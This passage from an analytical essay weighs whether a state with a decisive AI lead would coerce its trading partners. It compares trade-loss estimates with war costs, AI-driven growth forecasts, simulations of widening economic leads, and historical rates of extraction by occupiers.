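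Bloomberg Economics estimates, based on other modern wars, that a war would cost Taiwan 40 per cent of its GDP. Most of that loss would be war damage, but the United States would lose trade as well, because it could no longer buy what the damaged factories made. A leading state that used force against a supplier would run the same risk, even if it won.

### How the trade loss compares with the other costs

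The main estimates measure different things, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Estimate | What the loss covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare | End of all trade, long run | 2–8% | – |
| Boehm and colleagues | End of all trade, long run | 22% | 24% |
| Mayer and colleagues | Costlier trade during a US–China war | 1.3% | – |
| Bloomberg Economics | Chips, trade and finance in the first year of a war over Taiwan | 6.6% | 11% |

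In a war between the United States and China that damaged both economies, the trade loss (*L*) would be small next to the war damage (*K*) even without any effect from AI. If American output is 100, war damage in the model by Mayer and colleagues is 13 and the trade loss is 1.3, so trade affects the decision only if the expected gain is between 13 and 14.3. With a trade loss of 6.6, the upper limit rises to 19.6. War damage is larger in both cases, and the figure of 13 excludes deaths and any risk of nuclear war. Trade would matter more than war damage only if the war cut the United States off from trade with nearly every country and the estimate by Boehm and colleagues were roughly correct.

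Lost trade can do a leading state more economic harm than the fighting does if its own territory is safe. In the Taiwan scenario, the United States loses ships, aircraft and people, but its factories stay intact and most of the economic harm comes from missing supplies.

The calculation is also different when the threatened supplier can't hit back militarily. If Washington demanded a share of TSMC's profits, *K* might be little more than a damaged reputation. Suppose there were a one-in-ten chance that Taiwan would respond by cutting off its chips, and that losing them would cost the United States 3 per cent of a $30 trillion economy. The expected trade loss would be $90 billion, which could easily be the largest cost of making the demand.

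## Whether AI-driven growth makes a break in trade relatively cheaper

These estimates describe the American economy as it is now. An AI boom would make the leader much richer, and Patell and Guest worry that penalties which look large today would look trivial by then. Lost trade might be one of them. But trade could also grow along with the economy, or AI could make some imports more valuable, and then losing that trade would hurt as much as it would today, or more.

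A trade loss that is a smaller share of output can still deter the leader, because the inequality *pG* > *K* + *L* compares amounts of money. In the earlier example, a leader with an output of 100 passed up an expected gain of 22 because the trade loss of 5 and other costs of 20 added up to 25. If its output grows to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the trade loss falls from 5 per cent of output to 0.5 per cent, but the leader still holds back. If the expected gain and the other costs also grow tenfold while the trade loss stays at 5, the gain of 220 exceeds the total cost of 205, and the leader exploits its lead. Growth therefore makes the trade loss matter less to the decision only if that loss grows more slowly than the gain.

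### If trade stays the same size

If the dollar loss from a break in trade stayed constant while the American economy grew tenfold, even the highest estimate that Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare review would fall from about 8 per cent of output to 0.8 per cent. With continuous compounding, tenfold growth takes about 92 years at 2.5 per cent a year and a little under 8 years at 30 per cent. A government would therefore see a fall this large within its planning horizon only if AI made growth extremely fast.

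Trade would also be unlikely to stay the same size. Firms in a country with ten times the output would normally want more copper and chips. If the country's partners could not supply more, those firms would bid up prices, and the value of trade would rise even though the quantity did not. The value would stay level only if most of the growth came from things that need few extra imports, such as tutoring or legal advice from existing data centres, or if domestic substitutes appeared as fast as demand grew.

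### If trade grows with output

Most forecasts suggest that AI would increase trade more than output, which would make a break in trade relatively more costly. The WTO (World Trade Organization) estimates in its World Trade Report 2025 that AI could make world trade 34 to 37 per cent larger in 2040 than it would otherwise be. World output would be only 12 to 13 per cent larger, according to Reuters' *AI set to transform global trade, says World Trade Organization report* (2025). The ratio of trade to output would then be about a fifth higher. If the American import share also rose by a fifth, from 8 to 9.6 per cent of spending, the standard formula with a trade elasticity of 5 would put the loss from ending all trade at 2.0 per cent instead of 1.7.

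The forecast is only a rough guide to the effects of a decisive lead. It describes moderate growth, partly from lower trade costs, in scenarios that differ in how far economies catch up with one another in technology. A leader far ahead of all other economies might trade less relative to its output, but nothing in the forecast suggests that trade would stay flat while output grew.

If trade grew in line with output, a break would remove the same share of output as before. The harm from that loss would depend on how much people value extra consumption once they are rich. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Losing a share *s* of consumption then lowers well-being by −ln(1 − *s*) at any level of output, so a 5 per cent loss lowers it by 0.051 whether the country starts with 100 or 1,000.

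Well-being might level off faster than that. If it followed −1/*C*, where *C* is consumption, a 5 per cent loss would matter a tenth as much after tenfold growth, but so would a 5 per cent gain. A leader whose losses and gains grew in proportion to output would therefore make the same choice as before. Wealth makes a leader readier to give up trade only if exploitation offers something it values just as much when it is richer, such as security or dominance.

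Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, suggests that very large productivity gains from AI could shift political priorities away from maximising ordinary economic surplus. A government whose citizens were rich might accept a loss that a poorer one would refuse. But the paper's bargaining model gives a reason to doubt this, because the concession a rival can extract by threatening a trade crisis depends partly on how politically salient the resulting shortages would be. Voters who can't get a medicine or a car may be angry even if the missing goods are a tiny part of a huge economy.

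### Counting the loss as a delay

Fast growth does make a loss look smaller if one measures it in time. A country that loses a share *s* of its output once, and then grows at its old rate *g*, follows the same path as before but later. The delay is

−ln(1 − *s*) / *g*.

For a loss of 8 per cent, the delay depends on growth as follows:

| Growth per year | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4.2 years |
| 4% | 2.1 years |
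| 10% | 10 months |
| 30% | 3.3 months |
| 69% (output doubles every year) | 6 weeks |

Faster growth also makes much larger losses bearable on this measure. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut output to a third of its previous level. Recovery would take about 1.6 doublings, which is 55 years at 2 per cent growth but 19 months if output doubles every year. If output doubled every week, a rate Davidson also considers, recovery would take 11 days.

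The argument that rapid AI-driven growth makes a break in trade easier to bear has some merit, particularly for a government that worries about voters who compare their lives with a year ago. An economy that lost 8 per cent of its output and then grew by 30 per cent would end the year about 20 per cent larger than it began. With 2 per cent growth, it would end the year about 6 per cent smaller.

But however short the delay, the fast-growing economy's output in every later year is still 8 per cent lower than it would have been, unless the economy finds a way to catch up. A few months might also matter a great deal to a leader only a few months ahead of its rivals. If the break delayed AI development by as long as it delayed output, and the rivals carried on as before, a delay of 3.3 months would use up a three-month lead.

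The calculation also assumes that growth resumes at its old rate, which is the least plausible part of the argument if the leader has lost the chips and machines that its growth depended on. Suppose growth falls from 30 to 20 per cent for five years. Output at the end is then 39 per cent lower than it would have been. If a slow-growing country also lost a third of its growth, falling from 2 to about 1.3 per cent, its output would be only about 3 per cent lower after five years. Both countries lose the equivalent of 20 months of growth, but the fast-growing country loses a larger share of its output because it would have grown much more in that time.

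A small slowdown in growth can outweigh a large one-off loss of output. Over five years, a fall in growth from 30 to 28.3 per cent reduces output by as much as losing 8 per cent at the start.

### How fast growth might become

The bottom rows of the table need growth that no large economy has ever sustained. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that such growth is possible, partly because of the same feedback between output and AI labour that Davidson relies on. They add that an AI workforce could expand very quickly, and that rapid automation would add a further jump. They conclude that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly make growth about ten times as fast. They examine nine objections and find none decisive, but they do not think high confidence is warranted. Regulation might slow AI down, and an economy might run short of land,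 energy or capital, which take time to accumulate.

Most economists expect much less. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. The median forecast in every group was American growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with official and private projections of about 2 per cent or less. Even in a scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists expected growth of only 3.5 per cent by 2050, and the experts as a whole expected about 4 per cent. At those rates, an 8 per cent loss would set the United States back by a little over two years, rather than a few months.

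These forecasts do not come from doubts about AI progress, since the average economist gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Even very rapid progress would therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved until the effects showed up in economic output.

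The most developed argument for slow acceleration is about what economists call weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that all need one another. A machine can replace a person within a task, but no amount of one task makes up for a shortage of another. If AI performed some tasks infinitely well and everything else stayed the same, output would rise by a factor of

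(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)),

where *s* is those tasks' share of total costs and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Below 1, the tasks are complements. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. Infinitely productive software would therefore raise GDP by about 2 per cent if *σ* is 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent at 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

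If AI could do half of all paid work, which they put at a third of GDP, even infinite productivity in that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth if *σ* is 0.3. It would raise GDP by half at 0.5 and more than triple it at 0.75, so the gain depends heavily on *σ*, which is hard to measure.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate growth over time, letting automation speed up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation in American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been if growth had stayed constant. If instead machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (As with Davidson's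 equation, infinite income is a sign that the model has left out physical limits.)

The slower path depends on some shaky measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step they call "heroic". They also describe their numbers as preliminary. In their main estimate, machines in American business have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have. If automation happened at half the measured rate, that estimate falls to 0.1 points.

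Weak links also don't rule out explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this work with a model by Davidson and others, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti also find explosive growth once the last weak links disappear. The two camps therefore disagree more about how soon AI and robots will be able to do the hardest tasks to automate than about the mechanism.

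### If AI makes imports more valuable

Some weak links are abroad. Jones and Tonetti have in mind work that only people can do, but the same reasoning applies to imports that AI can't replace. Let the leader's output *Y* combine a domestic input *A*, which AI increases, with imports *M*, giving them equal weight:

*Y* = (½*A*^*r* + ½*M*^*r*)^(1/*r*), with *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. Suppose that a break in trade halves imports, which were 1 to begin with. The share of output that the leader loses depends on *σ* and on how far AI has increased *A*:

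| Elasticity of substitution | Loss before the AI boom (*A* = 1) | Loss after it (*A* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 33% | 48% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 27% | 14% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in *A* raises output from 1 to only 1.82, because the shortage of imports holds it back. Halving imports then cuts output to 0.95, which more than erases the gain from AI.

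With an elasticity of 2, output rises to 4.33 and the break reduces it to 3.74. The share of output lost is half as large as before, but the absolute loss has grown from 0.27 to 0.59. So *L* can rise even where AI reduces the share lost to a break, and exploitation becomes more attractive only if the gain rises faster than *L*.

Equal weights overstate US dependence on imports. If imports instead have a weight of 8 per cent and the elasticity is 0.5, halving them reduces output by 7 per cent before the boom and 32 per cent after it. With an elasticity of 2, the loss falls from 5 per cent before the boom to less than 2 per cent after it.

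This version also suggests a sign to look for. If imports are complements to AI, they become scarce relative to everything else and their price rises. Their share of American spending would go from 8 per cent to 47 per cent in the example. If they are substitutes, it would fall to less than 3 per cent. (Both figures assume that the quantity of imports stays the same. If imports also grew tenfold, the break would cost the same share of output as before the boom.)

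The realistic elasticity depends on the import. The trade elasticities in the previous section imply that imports as a whole are substitutes for domestic goods. In the simplest models, the elasticity of substitution is the trade elasticity plus 1, so it is 6 when the trade elasticity is 5, and 1.4 even on the estimate by Boehm and colleagues. This supports the view that growth would make a general break in trade relatively cheaper, at least in the long run, because a richer America could make its own goods such as shirts and furniture.

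The evidence for complements is about narrower inputs and shorter periods. A carmaker without magnets can't make up for them with better software, and a data centre without chips can't run AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damage to one link can cause very large losses. His example is hackers attacking the financial system, but a supplier that withheld a crucial component would have a similar effect. The loss would be larger if the rest of the chain could otherwise have produced more.

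AI might also change the elasticity. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses a single constant number for how well AI and human labour work together, though according to its documentation the real pattern is likely to be richer and to change over time. The same is probably true of imports. AI that was good at materials science might design a motor that needs no dysprosium, which would turn a complement into a substitute. Any inputs the leader still depended on would be the hardest to design around, and those have low elasticities.

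Weak links at home have a different effect. Jones and Tonetti mention caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If tasks like these hold back the American economy, *A* never grows tenfold. Foreign suppliers then gain little extra leverage from AI, but the leader also doesn't become rich enough for losing them to matter little.

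### Britain's growing dependence

Britain in the Industrial Revolution is a useful test because it led the world in technology and its economy grew a great deal. In *The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution*, Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor (2014) built a model of trade between Britain, North America and the rest of the world, and fitted it to data for the 1760s and the 1850s. They simulated the loss of most of Britain's trading partners by cutting the land, labour and capital of the other two regions to a twentieth. This would have reduced Britain's welfare by 3 or 4 per cent in the 1760s and by 25 to 30 per cent in the 1850s. Growth had made a break in trade far more harmful to Britain, even relative to its larger economy.

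To find out why, Clark and colleagues started with the Britain of the 1760s and added the changes of the next ninety years separately.

| Change added to the economy of the 1760s | Welfare loss from ending nearly all trade |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3% |
| Equal productivity growth in every industry | About 3.3% |
| Actual, uneven productivity growth | 9.4% |
| Growth of population and capital | 18.3% |
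| Uneven productivity growth together with more people and capital | About a third |

Productivity growth that was equal across industries barely changed the relative cost to Britain of a break in trade. Uneven growth raised it, because Britain became much better at making cotton cloth than at anything else and so gained more from specialising. By the 1850s its cotton industry sold about 60 per cent of its output abroad. Growth in population and capital had the largest effect. Britain had many more workers and machines on the same amount of land, so it had to import food and raw materials and pay for them with manufactures.

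An AI leader might follow a similar path. AI would probably improve some industries much faster than others, and a country that added many AI workers and robots would have far more labour and capital but no more lithium or copper in the ground. In the model of Clark and colleagues, growth in productivity, population and capital together made the average Briton 45 per cent better off. As in the example with complements, a break in trade could then have cancelled the gains from growth: losing a third of this higher income would have left people slightly worse off than in the 1760s.

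The parallel is limited because the United States has much more land and many more minerals than Britain had, and because AI might improve mining and recycling as quickly as manufacturing, whereas British farming improved slowly. Historians also disagree about how much Britain depended on trade. Knick Harley earlier estimated that self-sufficiency in 1860 would have cost only about 6 per cent of national income. Clark and colleagues' own estimate falls to 6.7 per cent only if they assume that British and foreign versions of nearly everything outside farming, textiles, iron and coal were almost interchangeable, which they consider unreasonable. Under their other assumptions, the loss is about 15 per cent or more.

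### What AI has done to the economy so far

AI has not yet made the United States much richer. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find that the effect on national productivity appears small. They think the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

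Small effects now are weak evidence against large ones later, because firms need time to reorganise around a new technology. Carollo and colleagues think that AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. They note that it already seems to be speeding up research, citing the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But the figures show that the growth that is supposed to shrink the trade loss has hardly started.

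Imports have already started to grow. American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, it was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that foreign suppliers provide three-quarters of this extra investment, including nearly 90 per cent of the computers, and thinks the true share could be higher. Because imports do not count towards GDP, the extra investment has raised American output by only about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

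So far, AI has added about three times as much to American imports of equipment as the building boom has added to output. The United States now depends more on a particular group of suppliers. This is not evidence that it depends more on trade in general, because other parts of the trade balance have moved the opposite way and the overall balance has hardly changed. Carollo and colleagues also report sharp price rises for memory chips and other inputs to data centres. This is consistent with these inputs being complements to AI, although prices may ease once manufacturers add capacity.

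A break that stopped these imports might do little immediate damage. In Furman's simulation, if the building boom ended and the related stock market gains were lost, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter of a point in the year after, which would not be a recession. But the simulation leaves out whatever the data centres would have added to productivity. If AI does eventually produce growth of 10 or 30 per cent a year, most of the damage from losing the chips would come from reaching that growth later, or from growing more slowly once it began. The leader would have to estimate that damage before seeing the growth.

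## How large the gain from exploiting an AI lead could be

The gain from exploitation (*G*) is only what coercion would add to the wealth and power a leader would have anyway. That might be a share of a partner's profits, control of its minerals, or a guarantee that the partner never catches up. RAND has modelled how far ahead AI could take a country, and scholars have studied how much conquerors extracted from industrial economies. Together, these studies put some limits on *G*, though neither kind measures it directly.

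### How far a lead could widen

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models a leader and a follower and tracks three gaps between them. Each gap is a logarithm, so 0 means parity and 4.6 means a hundredfold lead. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

- *Technology* (*x*), the quality of each side's AI, changes by *λ*₁*x* + *βz*. The first term is negative if the follower copies the leader, and positive if better AI helps to build still better AI. The second term is what the leader learns by using AI more widely.
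- *Deployment* (*z*), the amount of work that AI does in each economy, changes by *λ*₂*z* + *ρx*. Followers tend to catch up, so *λ*₂ is negative, but better AI encourages wider use.
- *Hardware* (*h*), the capacity to run AI, changes by *λ*₃*h* + *μy*, where *y* is the resulting gap in income per person. A richer country can build more data centres.

If the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows, deployment slows, and what it learns depends on *h* instead of *z*.

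A lead can widen even if the follower is good at copying. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by 20 per cent a year on their own, but each also adds 30 per cent of its size to the other each year. If the two gaps start out equal, both grow by 10 per cent a year. If each added only 10 per cent, both would shrink by 10 per cent a year. In general, the gaps widen if the product of the rates at which they add to each other, *βρ*, is larger than the product of the rates at which they shrink on their own, *λ*₁*λ*₂. Hardware can create a similar loop, in which higher income pays for data centres, which run more AI, which improves the technology and raises income again. A shortage of hardware then protects the leader, because the follower is too poor to build as fast.

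Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with 500 for each combination of four head starts and two speeds at which investment responds to higher productivity. The table gives rounded percentages.

| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
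| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start has little effect on how likely the gap is to widen, but it makes an extreme gap within 20 years more likely. The leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to become 100 times as rich in that time. In the other cases where the gap widens, it is usually small, and the leader ends up only 30 per cent richer on average.

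Sytsma drew most of the parameters evenly from wide ranges, so these percentages are not probabilities of dominance. About 62 per cent of the draws made technology self-reinforcing, which guarantees a widening gap in this model, and those draws produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Technology tended to spread to the follower in the other 1,500 or so draws, and only 82 of those led to a hundredfold gap. The results are therefore worrying if AI improves itself faster than rivals can copy it, but they suggest that extreme dominance is unlikely otherwise.

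The upper limit for self-reinforcement depends on two guesses. Sytsma takes an estimate that AI software improves at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year, and supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast. If half of the improvement counts towards technology in general, and the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed, the limit is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be 0.21, and the share of draws that are self-reinforcing would fall from 62 per cent to about 41 per cent.

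### What the follower could do about it

Sytsma also tests two ways a follower could respond once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" attacks the leader's technology, hardware and reinvestment together, for example by restricting its supply chains. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards and procurement rules to limit how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table shows how many of the hundredfold gaps each response prevents within the 20 years.

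| Response | Strength | Self-reinforcing technology | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

The follower has more time to respond in the cases without self-reinforcing technology. A shorter article by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to reach the hundredfold gap at about 14.5 years in those cases and about 10 years in the others. In both, a weak early response is more effective than a strong late one.

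Denial resembles the cutoff of chips and machines that partners might threaten. Where technology is self-reinforcing, strong denial that fails to prevent a hundredfold gap still delays it by 1.3 years on average. The follower would still be outgrown, but the delay could be expensive for the leader. In an economy that grows by 30 per cent a year, a 1.3-year setback leaves output roughly 30 per cent lower at any later date. That is far more than the loss from ending all American trade, which is usually put at 8 per cent or less.

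The comparison is loose because the model leaves out trade in goods and services. Both sides make the same single good, so the leader's production never depends on chips or magnets from the follower. Sytsma acknowledges that trade could widen or narrow the gaps, and that a follower that can import AI-intensive products might have less reason to develop its own. If so, a leader might prolong its lead by continuing to trade.

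Two other simplifications probably make dominance look easier to achieve. The model treats AI as a perfect replacement for human labour. In a version where people remain important to production, a lead in deployment adds less to income, though a decisive advantage can still arise. The model also keeps its parameters constant, but copying might speed up as the gap widens and there is more to copy, so the gap could level off at a large but finite size.

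### What would be left to take

In the simulations, the leader grows faster than its rival but does not coerce it. Sytsma describes a decisive economic advantage but explicitly makes no claim about coercive dominance. The model does not separate what the leader would gain through exploitation from what it would gain anyway.

The larger the lead, the less the leader would gain, relative to its own output, by taking a follower's wealth. If two countries have equal populations and the leader produces a hundred times as much per person, confiscating the follower's entire output every year would make the leader only 1 per cent richer. At a fivefold lead, the same confiscation would add 20 per cent. The leader would therefore gain most from extracting wealth before it has outgrown its partners, which is also when losing their trade would probably hurt it most.

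A leader that had already outgrown everyone would need some other motive, such as security, or land and minerals that limited its own growth. (The price of such resources would then rise and make their owners richer, which a model with one good cannot show.)

### How large the gain has to be

A small permanent gain can outweigh a temporary loss of trade. Suppose the leader loses 8 per cent of its output for five years and then recovers completely. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the loss has a present value of 37 per cent of one year's output. A permanent gain of 1.1 per cent of output would offset it.

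If the loss is a share *s* of output for *T* years, *r* is the discount rate and *p* is the chance of success, the gain has to be at least

*s*(1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *p*

as a share of output. With *s* at 8 per cent, this gives the following break-even points:

| Length of the trade loss | Discount rate | Success certain | One chance in two | One chance in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 11% |
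| 5 years | 10% | 3.1% | 6.3% | 31% |
| 20 years | 3% | 3.6% | 7.2% | 36% |
| Permanent | Any | 8% | 16% | 80% |

The calculation assumes that the gain starts immediately and lasts forever. If the gain lasted only as long as the trade loss, it would have to be 8 per cent even if success were certain. So the case for exploitation depends less on the size of the yearly gain than on whether the leader could keep it.

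Growth strengthens this dependence. The table assumes that output stays level. If output grew by 2 per cent a year, the relevant rate would be the discount rate minus the growth rate, or 1 per cent instead of 3, and the first break-even point would fall to 0.4 per cent. If growth exceeded the discount rate for ever, any permanent gain would outweigh any temporary loss. No economy can grow that fast for ever, but a government that expected several decades of very fast growth would have a similar reason to accept a large loss now.

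The table also leaves out the other costs (*K*). A 2 per cent risk of permanently halving output costs an expected 1 per cent of output every year, which raises the break-even gain in the first row from 1.1 to 2.1 per cent. A leader might face such a risk if some retaliation was unavoidable, for instance because it could not find all of a rival's submarines. A modest error in estimating the risk of retaliation would then matter more than a large error in estimating the value of trade.

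### What conquerors have extracted

Whether a leader could reach these break-even points depends on how much it could take from an unwilling partner. Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) examines German occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr between them, the Japanese empire, and Soviet economic relations with Eastern Europe during the Cold War. It finds that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing the population to cooperate, contrary to the common view that nationalism makes modern countries too hard to exploit. Developed economies may even be easier to control, because their people depend on wages, food deliveries and electricity, which gives an occupier more ways to pressure them.

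Occhino, Oosterlinck and White estimate in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* that France's payments to Germany between 1940 and 1944 required a 16 per cent cut in French consumption for twenty years. The estimate excludes the burden of wage and price controls and of the workers Germany drafted.

Two rough calculations show what such rates of extraction would mean for an AI leader:

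1. Liberman thinks it is cautious to count a conquered industrial country as worth half as much as a committed ally. Suppose a government can put 20 per cent of its own country's output towards its aims, and 10 per cent of a conquered partner's. If the partner's output is a fifth of the leader's, conquest yields 2 per cent of the leader's output a year.
2. Suppose instead that the partner's consumption is a fifth of the leader's output, and that the leader receives everything the partner gives up. A burden like the French one then yields 3.2 per cent of the leader's output for twenty years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, this is worth as much as a permanent gain of 1.4 per cent.

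Both yields exceed the 1.1 per cent that would offset the trade loss if success were certain. They fall short of the 2.1 per cent needed if there were also a 2 per cent risk of halving output, and of the 2.2 per cent needed if the attempt had even odds of success and no other costs. Extraction at historical rates would therefore be worthwhile only if it were safe and very likely to work.

This test probably overstates the trade loss, since attacking a single partner would be unlikely to end all the leader's trade. If the loss were 1 per cent of output for five years, a permanent gain of 0.14 per cent would be enough. But the test also leaves out the cost of the war and the occupation, and the risk of defeat. Germany lost the war despite extracting a great deal from France.

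Production has also changed since the cases that Liberman studied. *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks, 1999) concludes that four changes in the structure of global production have made conquering the most advanced economies significantly less rewarding. An invader that captured a coal mine and the steelworks next to it could keep both running, but one that captured a factory making AI chips in Taiwan would still need machines and spare parts from the Netherlands and chemicals from Japan.

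The two findings are compatible, because Brooks writes about recent changes in the richest countries and most of Liberman's cases are from before 1945. Together they suggest that an AI leader would gain more from seizing a mine or an oilfield than a chip factory, unless it also controlled the other stages of production. They also suggest that it would usually do better to demand a share of a foreign company's profits than to seize its factory, since a demand leaves the supply chain intact. If AI made it easier to run physical assets without local workers, the argument from globalised production would be weaker, but only for assets that don't depend on foreign suppliers.

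Being much stronger does not guarantee obedience either. Mateusz, in a LessWrong post written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far more powerful than its opponents but could not impose the governments it wanted. These wars are a limited guide to exploitation, because the United States was not mainly trying to extract wealth and did not rule as brutally as the occupiers in Liberman's cases. A democracy with an AI lead might be unwilling to use the methods that made conquest profitable, in which case its *G* would be smaller than the historical figures suggest.

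The post also discusses North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where a small group with Stone Age technology has driven off outsiders. Industrial states' technological lead over the islanders is larger than any that AI companies are likely to create between countries soon, but none of these states has imposed its will on them. One reason is that none would gain anything by it, so *G* can be almost zero even when a state has an overwhelming lead.

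### Wealth, risk and rank

The value of a gain also depends on what the leader wants. Suppose exploiting its lead would triple the leader's output. At a continuous growth rate of 30 per cent a year, output would triple anyway in 3.7 years, so exploitation would put the leader 3.7 years ahead on the same growth path.

Governments could value the 3.7 years very differently. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, the 3.7 years add the same amount to well-being in every later year, however rich the country becomes. If a government values each extra unit of output equally, the benefit grows with the economy, from twice today's output at the start to about 40 times after ten years.

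Even on the logarithmic view, a tripling of output would make up for the five-year trade loss in about four months. Caring less about extra wealth therefore doesn't make the loss of trade a strong deterrent when the possible gain is this large, but it does make a leader much less willing to gamble. The next table shows the lowest chance of success at which a permanent tripling of output is worth the risk of a permanent loss.

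| Output lost if the attempt fails | Leader values output itself | Leader values the logarithm of output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 39% |
| 90% | 31% | 68% |
| 99% | 33% | 81% |

A leader that values output itself needs only a one-in-three chance of success to justify a disarming strike, even if failure would destroy nearly everything. A leader that values the logarithm of output needs better than a four-in-five chance. The two could therefore agree about every fact and still make opposite decisions.

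A leader that cares about its rank may accept a loss of wealth. Suppose it has an output of 60 and the rest of the world has 40. A conflict destroys a fifth of both, leaving 48 and 32, and the leader then takes 8 from the others, so it has 56 and they have 24. The leader is poorer, but its share of world output has risen from 60 to 70 per cent. Mateusz makes a similar point about arms races, which can leave both sides worse off even if one gains power over the other.

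For such a leader, a trade loss that hurts its partners at least as much as it hurts the leader does not count as a loss. The inequality *pG* > *K* + *L* still applies, but the leader has to measure every term as a change in its rank, so *L* may be zero or negative.

A country may seek an AI lead to spread its values rather than to gain wealth or rank. Mateusz describes advocates of an AI race as wanting American values to shape the future, and quotes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for how a coalition of democracies might achieve this. The coalition would seek military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy. A leader with this aim might gain more by attracting partners than by exploiting them, and would lose some of its influence if it broke with them.

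### Who receives the gain

People with different aims shape a country's decision about whether to coerce its partners, and those who would profit from coercion may not be the ones who would bear the losses.

Sytsma notes that if AI replaced human labour completely, people's welfare would depend on what they owned and on government transfers. Suppose that when a country coerces a partner, the owners of its AI and mining companies gain 5, but its consumers lose 3 through higher prices and shortages. The country gains 2 overall, but a citizen who owns no shares and gets no transfer is worse off. A government that depended on the votes of such citizens would therefore have more reason to avoid coercion than one that depended on the owners.

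Companies' interests would also differ. A firm that earned most of its revenue selling AI services abroad would lose customers in a break with partners, while one that hoped to take over foreign mines might welcome it. Patell and Guest observe that American companies, rather than the government, currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI. The government could buy these capabilities from the companies while they remained independent. It would then get the strategic benefit of coercion, while the companies would bear much of the trade loss.

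Leaders' intentions can also change as power comes within reach (the type shift problem described earlier). Patell and Guest add that a decisive advantage would give officials far more power than they had ever had, so their past conduct would be weak evidence of how they would use it. Appointing people with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty might help, but even those people could change.

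Fear, like ambition, can raise the gain a government sees in exploiting an AI lead. In one version of the model, an aggressive government worries that a rival will build its own powerful AI and erase the lead unless someone uses it in time. If this government values exploitation at 20 and the danger of waiting at 15, only a penalty above 35 will make it keep its promise. Outsiders can't easily check the danger, so officials who wanted to exploit the lead could exaggerate the danger or sincerely believe an exaggerated estimate.

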